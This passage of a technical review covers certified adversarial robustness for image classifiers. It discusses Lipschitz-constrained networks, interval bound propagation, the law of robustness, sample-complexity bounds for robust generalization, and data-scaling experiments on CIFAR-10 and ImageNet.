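Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) say in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that the leading Lipschitz methods tend to underfit more than overfit. They started from LiResNet, a convolutional network with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. Its performance improved little beyond about a dozen blocks, and at that size it could not even overfit CIFAR-10.

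Their explanation resembles the one given for IBP in deep networks. Small overestimates of the layers' Lipschitz bounds compound with depth, so training has to make the function flatter than robustness requires. Stacking more of the same blocks would therefore add parameters but little usable capacity.

So Hu and colleagues added capacity elsewhere. They put eight dense (fully connected) layers of 2,048 neurons near the end of the network, and then made those layers orthogonal. In their CHORD layer, they add the identity matrix to the weight matrix and make the sum orthogonal with a Cholesky decomposition, a fast matrix factorization. The convolutional layers kept a softer control, in which the training loss includes the layers' Lipschitz constants. Certified test accuracy at 36/255 rose with each step:

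| Cumulative change | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 12 blocks of 512 channels | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Eight dense layers added | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| Existing dense layers before them made orthogonal | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| The eight dense layers replaced by CHORD layers | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| Better use of generated images | 78.1 | 50.1 |

The architecture changes account for 5.6 points on CIFAR-10. Using sixteen dense layers instead of eight added only another 0.3 points, and layers that mix information across the whole image added 0.2 or 0.3. The kind of constraint mattered about as much as the number of parameters. With everything else fixed, seven ways of constraining the dense layers gave between 75.4% and 78.1%, and the best two made the weights exactly orthogonal.

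We would expect these gains if the networks were underfitting, but they were measured on test images. Hu and colleagues do not report certified accuracy on the training images, so a smaller generalization gap could explain part of the gains. The Lipschitz certificate also leaves far more slack than IBP does on an IBP-trained network. Their final CIFAR-10 network has a certified test accuracy of 78.1% at radius 36/255, and its test accuracy under a standard set of attacks is 82.3%. At 108/255 the figures are 53.5% and 69.6%, so slack could account for up to 16 points of the certified error at that radius.

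### Fitting CIFAR-10 robustly

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested the capacity explanation by trying to overfit. They trained two 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, one convolutional and one fully connected, for 3,000 epochs without augmentation. They also raised the loss's offset to √2. The loss subtracts this offset from the correct class's score, so the network has to score the correct class above the others by a clear margin. An offset of √2 pushes training towards a certified ℓ2 radius of 1, about seven times the usual radius.

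Both networks fitted the training images robustly. The fully connected one had almost perfect certified accuracy on them even at radius 1. Both did much worse on test images at every radius.

The result also bears on IBP, although the norms differ. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, so a certificate at ℓ2 radius 1 covers it and any other ℓ∞ perturbation up to 4.6/255. A provably robust network can therefore fit nearly all of CIFAR-10's training set at the smaller IBP benchmark radius, where the CTBENCH results suggest that plain IBP fits only about 60%. Augmentation, architecture and training time differ, but certifiability itself cannot be limiting the IBP network at that radius. The result does not settle the question for the larger benchmark radius, 8/255, which would take a certificate at ℓ2 radius 1.74.

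Prach and Lampert also report certified accuracy on both training and test images, a pair of figures missing for IBP. With their normal settings, including augmentation and an offset of 1/4, the convolutional network certified 93% of training images and 62% of test images at 36/255. Its 38% certified test error therefore consists of 7 points of training error and a 31-point gap between training and test, which is the pattern one expects from a shortage of samples.

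Lipschitz-constrained networks might also generalize badly, because they lack common components such as max pooling and batch normalization. To check, Prach and Lampert built one 1-Lipschitz architecture and changed only the loss, which divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. With t = 0, the loss does not depend on the overall size of the scores, so tiny margins are not penalized, and the network reached 93.2% natural and 0.0% certified test accuracy. With t = 0.1, small scores are penalized, and it reached 76.8% natural and 61.7% certified accuracy. The 93.2% is close to the 94% of their ordinary convolutional network, so the missing components do not prevent good generalization. No setting they tried gave both high natural and high certified accuracy.

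### Why both findings can hold

The two groups trained on very different data. Prach and Lampert trained their overfitted networks on the same 50,000 images for 3,000 epochs. In Hu and colleagues' final recipe, generated images made up three quarters of each batch, and even their LiResNet baseline used some. A network with ample capacity to fit the 50,000 images can still have too little to fit data that includes generated images.

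Augmentation also makes the training data harder to fit, because the network must fit many variants of each image. Its effect was largest when Prach and Lampert reduced every image to its first 16 principal components, the directions along which CIFAR-10 images vary most. Certified training accuracy on these simplified images was 64% with augmentation and 97% without. Someone who saw only the 64% would probably conclude that the network lacked capacity. On full images, the network reached 93% with augmentation, so augmentation alone does not make these networks underfit badly at a radius of 36/255.

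Training time also matters. Prach and Lampert note that robust overfitting takes a great many epochs, while Hu and colleagues' training curves stop at 800. The margin in the loss is a less likely explanation. Hu and colleagues trained for radii up to 108/255, or 0.42, which is harder than 36/255 but much easier than the radius of 1 at which the fully connected network succeeded.

Prach and Lampert caution that fitting 50,000 images does not show that a network could fit the whole distribution they came from. They expect larger models to help once the training set grows by a few orders of magnitude. I think training set size reconciles the two findings. At the usual radius, capacity is not the main limit on the original CIFAR-10 images, but it becomes one as the training set grows. This would also explain why extra dense layers helped Hu and colleagues, who trained on many more images.

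### The law of robustness

How many parameters does a robust fit need? Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound. Take n examples with d input values each, and a function with p parameters. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the part of the variation in the labels that the inputs cannot predict. If the function's squared training error is below σ² by some amount η, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant L is at least of the order of

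(η/σ) · √(nd/p)

Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a moderate Lipschitz constant takes about nd.

The proof assumes that the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, as Gaussians and many other high-dimensional distributions do. Under isoperimetry, a function that changes slowly takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. If a function with Lipschitz constant L is chosen before the data are seen, the chance that its value at a random d-dimensional input is far from its average is about exp(−d/L²). To match n random labels of +1 and −1, the function must be far from its average on many of the inputs, which has a chance of about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters of limited size contains roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them fits the labels is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This chance is tiny unless L reaches √(nd/p).

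The bound is nearly the best possible, because placing a smooth bump of the right height on each training input fits the data, and storing the n inputs and their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

Later work has removed some of the assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke assumed bounded weights, and they showed that the law can fail for three-layer networks without this bound. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law for two-layer ReLU networks with unbounded weights, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers functions with several outputs, such as multi-class classifiers. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out that the Lipschitz constant alone is not very informative about a classifier, because the classifier's scores can be rescaled. They instead use the average distance from an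 input to the decision boundary, and again find that fitting the data with a large average distance requires about nd parameters.

The law does not seem to explain underfitting by itself. Many certified networks have fewer weights than nd, which is about 154 million for CIFAR-10. But Béthune and colleagues' random-label network, trained on a dataset of the same size and dimension, certified 91% of its training images with only about 4.3 million weights.

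The conflict disappears once the units match. The law applies to inputs scaled so that typical ones lie about 1 apart. Colour values in CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, which puts typical images about 20 apart. A score of +1 or −1 with a certified radius of 0.14 allows a slope of 7 per unit of pixel distance, or about 140 in the law's units. Setting √(nd/p) equal to 140 gives p of about 8,000, fewer than the 50,000 needed to fit the labels at all. For a radius of 1, the same calculation gives about 400,000. These estimates are rough because they ignore the law's unknown constants and assume that photographs satisfy isoperimetry, but they suggest that the law restricts networks of normal size very little at the radii people test on CIFAR-10.

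Bubeck and Sellke also estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this estimate highly speculative. It is based on 14 million images and an effective dimension well below the number of pixels. Robust models at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, and they suggested that good robust models for ImageNet might not exist yet because nobody had trained a large enough one. The issue of units applies here too, since the estimate assumes robustness at distances comparable to those between images.

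Adding parameters helps only up to a point. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) shows that once the number of noisy examples is more than exponentially large in the dimension, no function of any size can fit them all with a bounded Lipschitz constant. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a function fits noisy labels perfectly, its robust squared error on new data exceeds its robust training error by at least σ² − (L · radius)². The law of robustness therefore describes how many parameters a smooth fit needs, but part of that fit may be memorized noise.

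### Scaling to a billion parameters

Until recently, nobody could test whether size was the obstacle, because orthogonal layers were too slow to train in large networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids much of the computation that made them slow. Most earlier methods store an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one at every training step. LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrix directly by multiplying it by a small rotation, which can be approximated well with a few matrix products. It also replaces convolutions with shifts that move some channels by one pixel, which leaves all vector lengths unchanged.

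On the small datasets, without generated images, quadrupling the number of parameters had mixed effects. All figures are test accuracies in per cent, and the radii are in the ℓ2 norm:

| Dataset | Parameters | Natural | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
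| CIFAR-100 | 64 million | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 million | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the larger network has higher certified accuracy at radius 36/255 but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues report that scaling LipNeXt further keeps raising natural accuracy but lowers certified accuracy, which they attribute to robust overfitting on a small dataset. They give no training accuracies, and the pattern could also come from a shift along the trade-off between natural and certified accuracy, like the one a higher temperature produces. However, one result supports the overfitting explanation. After they added generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised natural accuracy and certified accuracy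 at all three radii on CIFAR-10, whereas a shift along the trade-off alone should have lowered some of them.

On ImageNet, larger networks were consistently more accurate. Without generated data, LipNeXt reached 55.9% natural accuracy and 40.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 with 1 billion parameters, and 57.0% and 41.2% with 2 billion. The best earlier network trained without generated data had 86 million parameters and reached 49.3% and 37.6%. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network.

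Runs on 400 of the ImageNet classes varied width and depth separately. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Increasing depth at a fixed width brought diminishing returns, even with exactly orthogonal layers. Certified accuracy rose from 22.4% at 8 layers to 26.9% at 64, and was no higher at 128.

ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million images, so even the largest LipNeXt has only about 1,600 parameters per image, whereas the 256-million-parameter network has about 5,100 per CIFAR-10 image. That may be why larger networks still do better on ImageNet but have begun to do worse on CIFAR-10. The ratio cannot be the whole reason, since CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 and the larger network did better there at every radius. Still, a Lipschitz-constrained network is most likely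 to lack capacity on ImageNet, and measuring certified accuracy on the training images would show whether it does.

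## Why might robust generalization need more samples?

The sample-complexity diagnosis comes from work on adversarial training. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports on a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks. Under attack, the network fitted the training images almost perfectly but reached only 47% accuracy on test images. Its test accuracy without attacks was about 87%, so its standard generalization was much better than its robust generalization. On MNIST, the same procedure reached around 90% accuracy under attack, with only a small gap between training and test.

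The generalization gap therefore accounted for nearly all of the robust error on CIFAR-10. To find out whether such a gap can be unavoidable, Schmidt and colleagues studied two artificial data distributions that are simple enough to analyse exactly.

### The Gaussian model

In a simple example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yθ + noise. The vector θ has d coordinates and length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise has standard deviation σ = c · d^(1/4) in every coordinate, where c is a small constant. In high dimensions, the noise in any single coordinate is much larger than the signal.

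One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. Use w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of w · x′ for a new input x′. Write w as θ + σg and y′x′ as θ + σg′, where g and g′ are independent standard Gaussian vectors. Then

w · (y′x′) = θ·θ + σ(θ·g + θ·g′) + σ²(g·g′)

The first term, d, is the signal. The middle terms are of order σ√d = c · d^(3/4), negligible next to d when d is large. The last term is of order σ²√d = c²d. The signal therefore exceeds the noise by a factor of about 1/c², whatever the dimension, because weak evidence from many coordinates adds up.

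Small perturbations add up in the same way. An ℓ∞ adversary moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of |wⱼ|. If the learner averages n examples, the noise in each weight falls to σ/√n. While that is still well above 1, |wⱼ| averages about 0.8σ/√n, and the adversary removes about 0.8εσd/√n from a score of about d. The prediction survives if

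n > 0.64 · ε²σ² = 0.64 · c²ε²√d

This matches the order of ε²√d that Schmidt and colleagues prove sufficient for radii up to 1/4. For example, let d = 100 million, c = 0.3 and the entries of θ be ±1, so that σ = 30. A classifier built from one example makes almost no ordinary errors but is robust only up to a radius of about 0.04. Robustness at a radius of 0.25 takes about 40 examples.

A cleverer learner can save at most a logarithmic factor. Suppose that θ is itself random, with standard Gaussian entries. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is some vector z, whose entries have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)). Given what the learner has seen, new examples of the two classes come from identical Gaussian clouds centred on z and −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε, the adversary can subtract z from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both clouds then sit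 at the origin, and no classifier can beat a coin toss. The largest of d Gaussian entries is about √(2 ln d) times the typical one, so the attack works for n up to roughly

ε²σ² / (2 ln d), which is of order ε²√d / log d

The adversary can erase everything the learner has learned from the data so far. The argument applies to any model and any amount of computing power.

The gap is much smaller at the dimension of real benchmarks. With d = 3,072 and the same c, a classifier built from a single example would already be robust at radius 0.25. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) restates the model so that ordinary accuracy takes n₀ examples instead of one. Robustness then takes about ε²√(d/n₀) times as many, and the gap opens only when d is far larger than n₀/ε⁴. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers need thousands of images, so d/n₀ is about 1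 or less. The Gaussian model proves that a gap can exist, but it can't explain how large the gap is on CIFAR-10.

### When the gap depends on the classifier

The second model has only black and white pixels. Its pattern θ has d entries, each +1 or −1. In an example of class y, each pixel matches the corresponding entry of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ and is flipped otherwise, where τ (here a bias, not tightness) is of order d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. A linear classifier needs on the order of √d/log d examples to be robust at radii comparable to τ, and beyond a radius of 3τ no linear classifier is robust, regardless of the amount of training data.

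But a learner can first round each pixel to the nearer of −1 and +1. For any radius below 1, rounding undoes the perturbation, so one example is enough for robustness too. In this model, robustness requires extra samples only when the learner uses the wrong kind of classifier.

MNIST images are nearly black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed thresholding layer in front of their MNIST network, the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. The layer adds no capacity, since the original network could have learned it. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

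Interval bounds handle thresholding very well. For a pixel p, the small network 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(ap + 1)), with a = 1/(1 − ε), outputs exactly +1 or −1 over the whole allowed interval. IBP therefore computes an interval of zero width for each pixel before the network combines pixels. This may partly explain why IBP training loses so little accuracy on MNIST.

### No free robustness

The gap in the Gaussian model grows like the square root of the dimension. Prach and Lampert, whose overfitting experiments appear above, constructed a problem where it grows exponentially. They fix the number of training examples, n, and then build a family of distributions on which n examples are far too few for robust generalization.

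The data have dimension d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7. The first d − 1 features are independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, so they pick one of the 2^(d−1) corners of a hypercube. A rule φ assigns a label to every corner, and the last feature is δ · φ(corner) for some tiny δ. The label can therefore be determined from the sign of the last feature, or from the corner if φ is known. The family contains one distribution for every possible φ.

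For n = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, log₂ n is 15.6, which rounds to 16, so d is 16 + 7 = 23. There are 22 coin flips and 2²², or about 4.2 million, corners.

An accurate classifier is trivial to find, because the linear rule "predict the sign of feature 23" is right on every input from every distribution in the family.

A classifier that rounds the first 22 features to ±1 and then looks up φ has 100% robust accuracy, because rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1.

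No learner can find the robust classifier from 50,000 examples, except by luck. The proof has four steps:

1. The adversary sets feature 23 to zero. This costs only δ and leaves the learner with the corner alone.
2. If the test corner also occurred in the training data, assume that the learner gets it right.
3. If it did not occur, the learner has nothing to go on. Averaged over all rules φ, the labels of the other corners carry no information about this one, so any prediction is wrong half the time.
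4. The training data cover at most 50,000 of the 4,194,304 corners, so a test example lands on a covered corner with a probability of at most 1.2%. The average robust error is therefore at least ½ × (1 − 0.012), or 49.4%.

In general, the bound is ½ − n/2^d, and the 7 in the definition of d keeps the bound above 49% for every n. To reduce the average robust error to 1%, a learner would have to see 98% of the corners, which takes about 16 million random examples.

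Step 3 limits what the theorem implies about photographs because it averages over the rules φ, almost all of which are lookup tables with no pattern. A learner that tried simple rules first would find a simple φ, such as "copy the first coin flip", from a handful of examples. The classes of natural images are generally believed to have patterns, and convolutional networks work partly because they favour the right kinds of pattern.

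### How much data is always enough?

Prach and Lampert give an upper bound that is also exponential in the dimension d. If all inputs lie in the unit cube [0, 1]^d and some classifier is perfectly robust at an ℓ∞ radius δ, then 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples suffice for an average robust accuracy of 99% at radius δ/2. The learner can achieve this by copying the label of the nearest training example.

Inputs of different classes must be at least 2δ apart, because otherwise the regions around them would overlap. If the cube is divided into K = ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes of width δ, a test input is within δ of any training example in its box and so has the same label. After a perturbation of less than δ/2, the input is still less than 3δ/2 from that example and more than 3δ/2 from every example of another class, so its nearest training example still has the correct label. With n training examples, the chance that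 a test input falls into a box with no training example is at most K/(e · n), which is about 1% for n = 37K.

At a δ of 8/255, CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would require about 10⁴⁶²⁵ images. This is far too pessimistic, because real images fill only a tiny part of the cube. From the distances between neighbouring CIFAR-10 images, Prach and Lampert estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 28. Even so, it would take at least 10³¹ images for a typical test image to have a neighbour within an ℓ2 distance of about 1. But the nearest-neighbour rule is a poor learner for images, and a network that exploits their structure can need far fewer images.

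### Does CIFAR-10 resemble the hypercube?

The construction relies on a feature that predicts the label well but is too small for a robust classifier to use. Prach and Lampert looked for such features in CIFAR-10 by projecting the images onto subsets of their principal components, numbered from highest to lowest variance. They trained an ordinary convolutional network and a 1-Lipschitz one on each projected dataset, and measured certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

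| Components kept | Share of variance | Natural test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified training accuracy, 1-Lipschitz | Certified test accuracy, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The third row contains the small, useful features. An ordinary network classifies 85% of test images correctly from these directions, which hold only 2% of the variance, while the 1-Lipschitz network does no better than guessing, even on its training images. The fourth row is most like the hypercube, since it combines large features that generalize badly with small ones that generalize well. The ordinary network does almost as well there as on full images, but the 1-Lipschitz network does only 4 points better than with the 16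 large components alone.

In the second row, an ordinary network still reaches 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without the small directions. In the hypercube, by contrast, no learner can do better than guessing once the small feature is removed. So at most a few points of ordinary networks' accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 come from features that robust networks can't use.

Components 513 to 3,072 may also be large enough for robust use. If colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, their 2% of the variance corresponds to a typical ℓ2 length of about 2, which is 14 times the perturbation radius of 0.14. The typical size along each direction is only about 0.04, but a perturbation within that radius cannot cancel all 2,560 directions at once. The failure of the 1-Lipschitz network may therefore be partly due to its training loss, whose temperature matters most when margins are small.

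The last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, are a clearer case. Restricted to these components, typical images are only about 0.28 apart, the minimum distance at which two images of different classes can both have certificates of radius 0.14. An ordinary network still reaches 39% accuracy on these components.

### Why unlabelled images can close the gap

A robust prediction has to be right at the image itself and constant around it. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, write this as

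robust error ≤ natural error + share of inputs where a perturbation changes the prediction

and Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, use a similar split. The second term involves no labels, so a learner can reduce it with unlabelled images. It is also the larger of the two. Uesato and colleagues cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 87% natural accuracy and 46% accuracy under attack at 8/255, which puts 13 points of error in the first term and 41 in the second.

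In the Gaussian model, the method that exploits this is self-training. A first classifier, built from a few labelled examples, guesses labels for the unlabelled ones, and the learner then averages all the inputs, each multiplied by its guessed label. Correct guesses contribute θ to the average and wrong ones −θ. If two thirds of the guesses are right, the average comes to θ/3 plus noise. It has the right direction, and a linear classifier depends only on direction. The signal is a third as strong, so about nine times as many examples are needed to suppress the noise to the same relative level. (The guesses also depend slightly on the noise, which the full proofs take into account.)

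Carmon and colleagues prove that n₀ labelled examples and 288 · n₀ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled ones suffice for a robust error of 0.1%. If every example is labelled, their bound is 4 · n₀ε²√(d/n₀), which is smaller by a factor of 72 whatever the dimension. For Schmidt and colleagues' original version of the model, Uesato and colleagues show that one labelled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough. Robust learning thus needs many more inputs than standard learning, but hardly any more labels.

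Irrelevant examples increase the amount of unlabelled data needed. Carmon and colleagues find that if only a fraction α of the unlabelled examples are relevant, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant examples, and therefore 1/α² times as many examples in total. If half are irrelevant, it needs four times as many in total.

Self-training would also work in the hypercube, because the linear rule labels every unlabelled example correctly, but the learner would still need about 16 million unlabelled examples. Data from a generative model trained on the same 50,000 examples would not help there, because those examples contain no information about φ at other corners. Generated data can help only where the generative model captures a pattern that the classifier would otherwise miss.

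### Worst-case theory finds no gap

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) seem at first to contradict all this. Their results use the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. If some classifier in a class of VC dimension k makes no errors, ordinary learning needs on the order of k/e examples to reach an error of e. Both papers prove that robust learning needs no more than that, up to a constant factor, for any type of perturbation. The best earlier bound could be exponential in k.

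VC bounds cover the worst distribution for a class, so there is no contradiction. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so about d examples suffice for both ordinary and robust learning. In the Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs only one example because the distribution is unusually easy, and robust learning needs about √d, still well below d. In the hypercube with 22 coin flips, a class that contains all the robust classifiers has a VC dimension of about 4.2 million. Ordinary learning needs far fewer examples than that only because a much simpler rule works. A gap between the two kinds of learning therefore depends on the distribution having an easy solution that is accurate but not robust.

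The new results also depend on how the learner works. Adversarial training is an attempt at robust empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the member of the class with the fewest robust errors on the training data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved earlier that for some classes of VC dimension 1, no learner that outputs a single member of the class, as this method does, becomes robust, however much data it has. The learners in the 2026 papers instead train many robust minimizers on random subsets of the data and take a majority vote.

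Voting helps because, although each member may misclassify some perturbation of a test input, only a few members misclassify any given perturbation. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof relies on each member correctly classifying every perturbation of the examples it was trained on. If the vote often failed on examples left out of training, one could tell from a member's errors which examples it was not trained on. A class of small VC dimension has too few error patterns for that, so the vote can fail on at most 60k of the left-out examples.

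The number of voters can be large. Montasser proves that for some classes, a learner that can only call a robust minimizer needs 2^(k+1) − 1 calls, even with unlimited data. For many natural classes, the number is far smaller.

Certifying the vote would also be difficult. The theorem is most useful at inputs where most of the networks can be fooled, each by a different perturbation. Checking each network separately can't certify the vote at these inputs, because that method needs more than half of the networks to be provably stable. A verifier would have to analyse all the networks jointly.

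### When more data hurts

More data can also lower natural accuracy. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, study the Gaussian model with a loss of −y(w · x) and a limit on the size of each weight. Robust training then gives a feature a weight of the largest allowed size if the average of the feature times the label over the training data exceeds ε in absolute value, and gives it zero weight otherwise.

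For one feature with a true mean of 1, a noise level of 2 and a radius of 1.2, the expected natural score is 32% of the best possible with one example and 41% with four, but only 16% with 100 and below 0.1% with 1,000. With few examples, noise often pushes the magnitude of the sample average above 1.2, usually with the correct sign, so training keeps the feature. As the number of examples grows, the average settles near 1, which is below the radius, and training discards the feature.

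When the radius is small compared with the mean, more data always helps. When the radius is in an intermediate range just below the mean, the loss falls, rises and falls again as the data grow. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) finds a similar threshold for the difference in natural loss between robust and ordinary training. Above that threshold, the difference grows with every added example.

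Both papers measure the loss on unperturbed inputs. At a radius of 1.2, the feature in the example cannot support robust predictions, so discarding it is correct, and more data makes the learner discard it more reliably. The results suggest that at a large radius, extra data could raise certified accuracy while lowering natural accuracy. They don't show that more data reduces robust accuracy.

### Bounds on the gap itself

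Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random signs on the training inputs, and it limits how far training and test loss can differ for any function in the class. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) prove in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* that, for linear classifiers with weights of ℓ2 norm at most W, an ℓ∞ adversary of radius ε raises this complexity by up to εW√(d/n), where d is the input dimension and n is the number of training samples. They also prove that the robust complexity is never below a constant fraction of that term. The √d appears because the adversary's effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which can be up to √d times their ℓ2 norm, and it disappears if that sum is bounded directly.

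For neural networks with a limit r on the product of the layers' largest singular values, they show that the robust complexity is at least of the order of

r · (typical input length + ε√d) / √n

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ε√d is 1.74, while a typical image lies about 14 from the average image, so the term the adversary adds is about an eighth of the existing one. Image lengths also grow with √d, so by this measure higher dimension alone does not make the robust problem much harder.

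Yin and colleagues also prove a bound for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using a certified loss based on semidefinite programming rather than IBP. Semidefinite programming bounds the worst case much more tightly than IBP but is much slower. The robust test error is at most the share of training examples whose certified margin is below a chosen threshold γ, plus complexity terms that shrink with n. The term due to the adversary is 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n), where b₁ limits the sum of the absolute first-layer weights and b₂ limits a norm of the second layer. This term does not depend explicitly on the dimension, although b₁ may well grow with it.

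*Bridging the Gap* (2024) and *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) both point out that bounds of this kind compare the true robust test loss with a different, larger training loss, so they do not bound the robust generalization gap. This objection is fair for adversarial training, which never minimizes the larger loss, but it matters much less for certified training, which does minimize it. The proof by Yin and colleagues also bounds the certified test error, because their loss takes its maximum value whenever the certificate fails.

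The bound suggests that a certified loss could shrink the generalization gap. IBP's loss already acts somewhat like an L1 penalty, which would keep the adversary's term small. But the bound holds for every network in a class, so it gives little information about how much data a particular trained network needs.

### What carries over to certified training

None of these problems needs more examples for certified robustness than for robustness, apart from constant factors. The lower bounds apply to certified learners because certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy. The upper bounds also carry over in these models, though they might not in general, since a classifier can be robust without a verifier being able to prove it. The Gaussian classifier is a single linear layer, for which IBP is exact, and the thresholding classifier also has exact interval bounds. In the hypercube, corners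 are at least 2 apart, so for every φ there is a 1-Lipschitz function that equals the correct label at each corner and certifies an ℓ2 radius of 1. The nearest-neighbour rule also has a certificate, because half the difference between the distances to the nearest example of another class and of the predicted class is a 1-Lipschitz function.

None of this covers deep networks trained on interval bounds, for which there is still little theory. Learners that output a single member of their class can fail with any training loss, including a bound-based one, but only for specially built classes. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes how a smaller Lipschitz constant tightens bounds on the generalization gap. Limiting the constant cannot be enough, though, since every rule in the hypercube family has a 1-Lipschitz classifier and the family still takes exponentially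 many examples to learn. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses formal certification to compute how much a trained model could depend on individual training examples, and derives a bound on the generalization gap from that. It does not give the number of examples that certified training needs.

All of these theorems also address only generalization from training data to new data. They are most relevant to networks that fit their training images robustly, as Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks do. Plain IBP at 8/255 seems to fit even its training images poorly, so a shortage of samples could explain most of the loss only indirectly, through stricter regularization.

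## How much does extra data improve certified accuracy?

Theoretical results show that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, but they don't establish how many more images a CIFAR-10 network needs. The direct way to find out is to train networks on different amounts of data and measure their certified accuracy.

### Subsets of real images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of it. When they cut the training set to a tenth, they trained for ten times as many epochs, which kept compute the same. Each doubling of the training set raised certified test accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 by about 5 points.

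In repeat experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-100, certified accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the training set size. It stays near chance with few images, as at the start of the CIFAR-100 curve, then rises in a nearly straight line and flattens as it approaches 100%, as on MNIST. Convolutional and fully connected 1-Lipschitz networks reached similar accuracy after long training. Convolutions help a great deal in ordinary training because they build in the assumption that nearby pixels are related, but here that assumption seems to do little to reduce the number of examples needed.

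With the dataset fixed, extra epochs improved certified accuracy less and less until it levelled off, so more compute is a poor substitute for more data.

Prach and Lampert offer two tentative reasons for the straight line. First, suppose the prediction for a test image depends only on its k nearest training images. When the n-th training image is added, it is among those k with probability k/n. Going from n₁ to n₂ images therefore adds roughly k · ln(n₂/n₁) useful images, so every doubling adds the same number. The second reason is based on the distance from a test image to its nearest training image. If CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of about 28, this distance shrinks like n^(−1/28), so each doubling cuts it by about 2.4%, and 20 times as much data cuts it by only 10%.

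The convolutional 1-Lipschitz network certified 62% of test images after training on the full dataset. If certified accuracy kept rising by the same amount with each doubling of the data, reaching 90% would take 5.6 more doublings, or about 2.4 million real images. The gains must shrink before accuracy reaches 100%, though. A logistic curve that starts at the 10% chance level and has the same slope at 62% puts the requirement at about 11 million. Both estimates extrapolate well beyond the data, so they indicate only the rough scale.

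### Unlabelled photographs

Carmon and colleagues, whose analysis of self-training appears in the previous section, also tested it on real images. They added 500,000 unlabelled photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, and used an ordinary classifier to predict their labels. They certified the network with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes a majority vote, and calculates a certified radius from the size of the majority. The radius holds with high probability.

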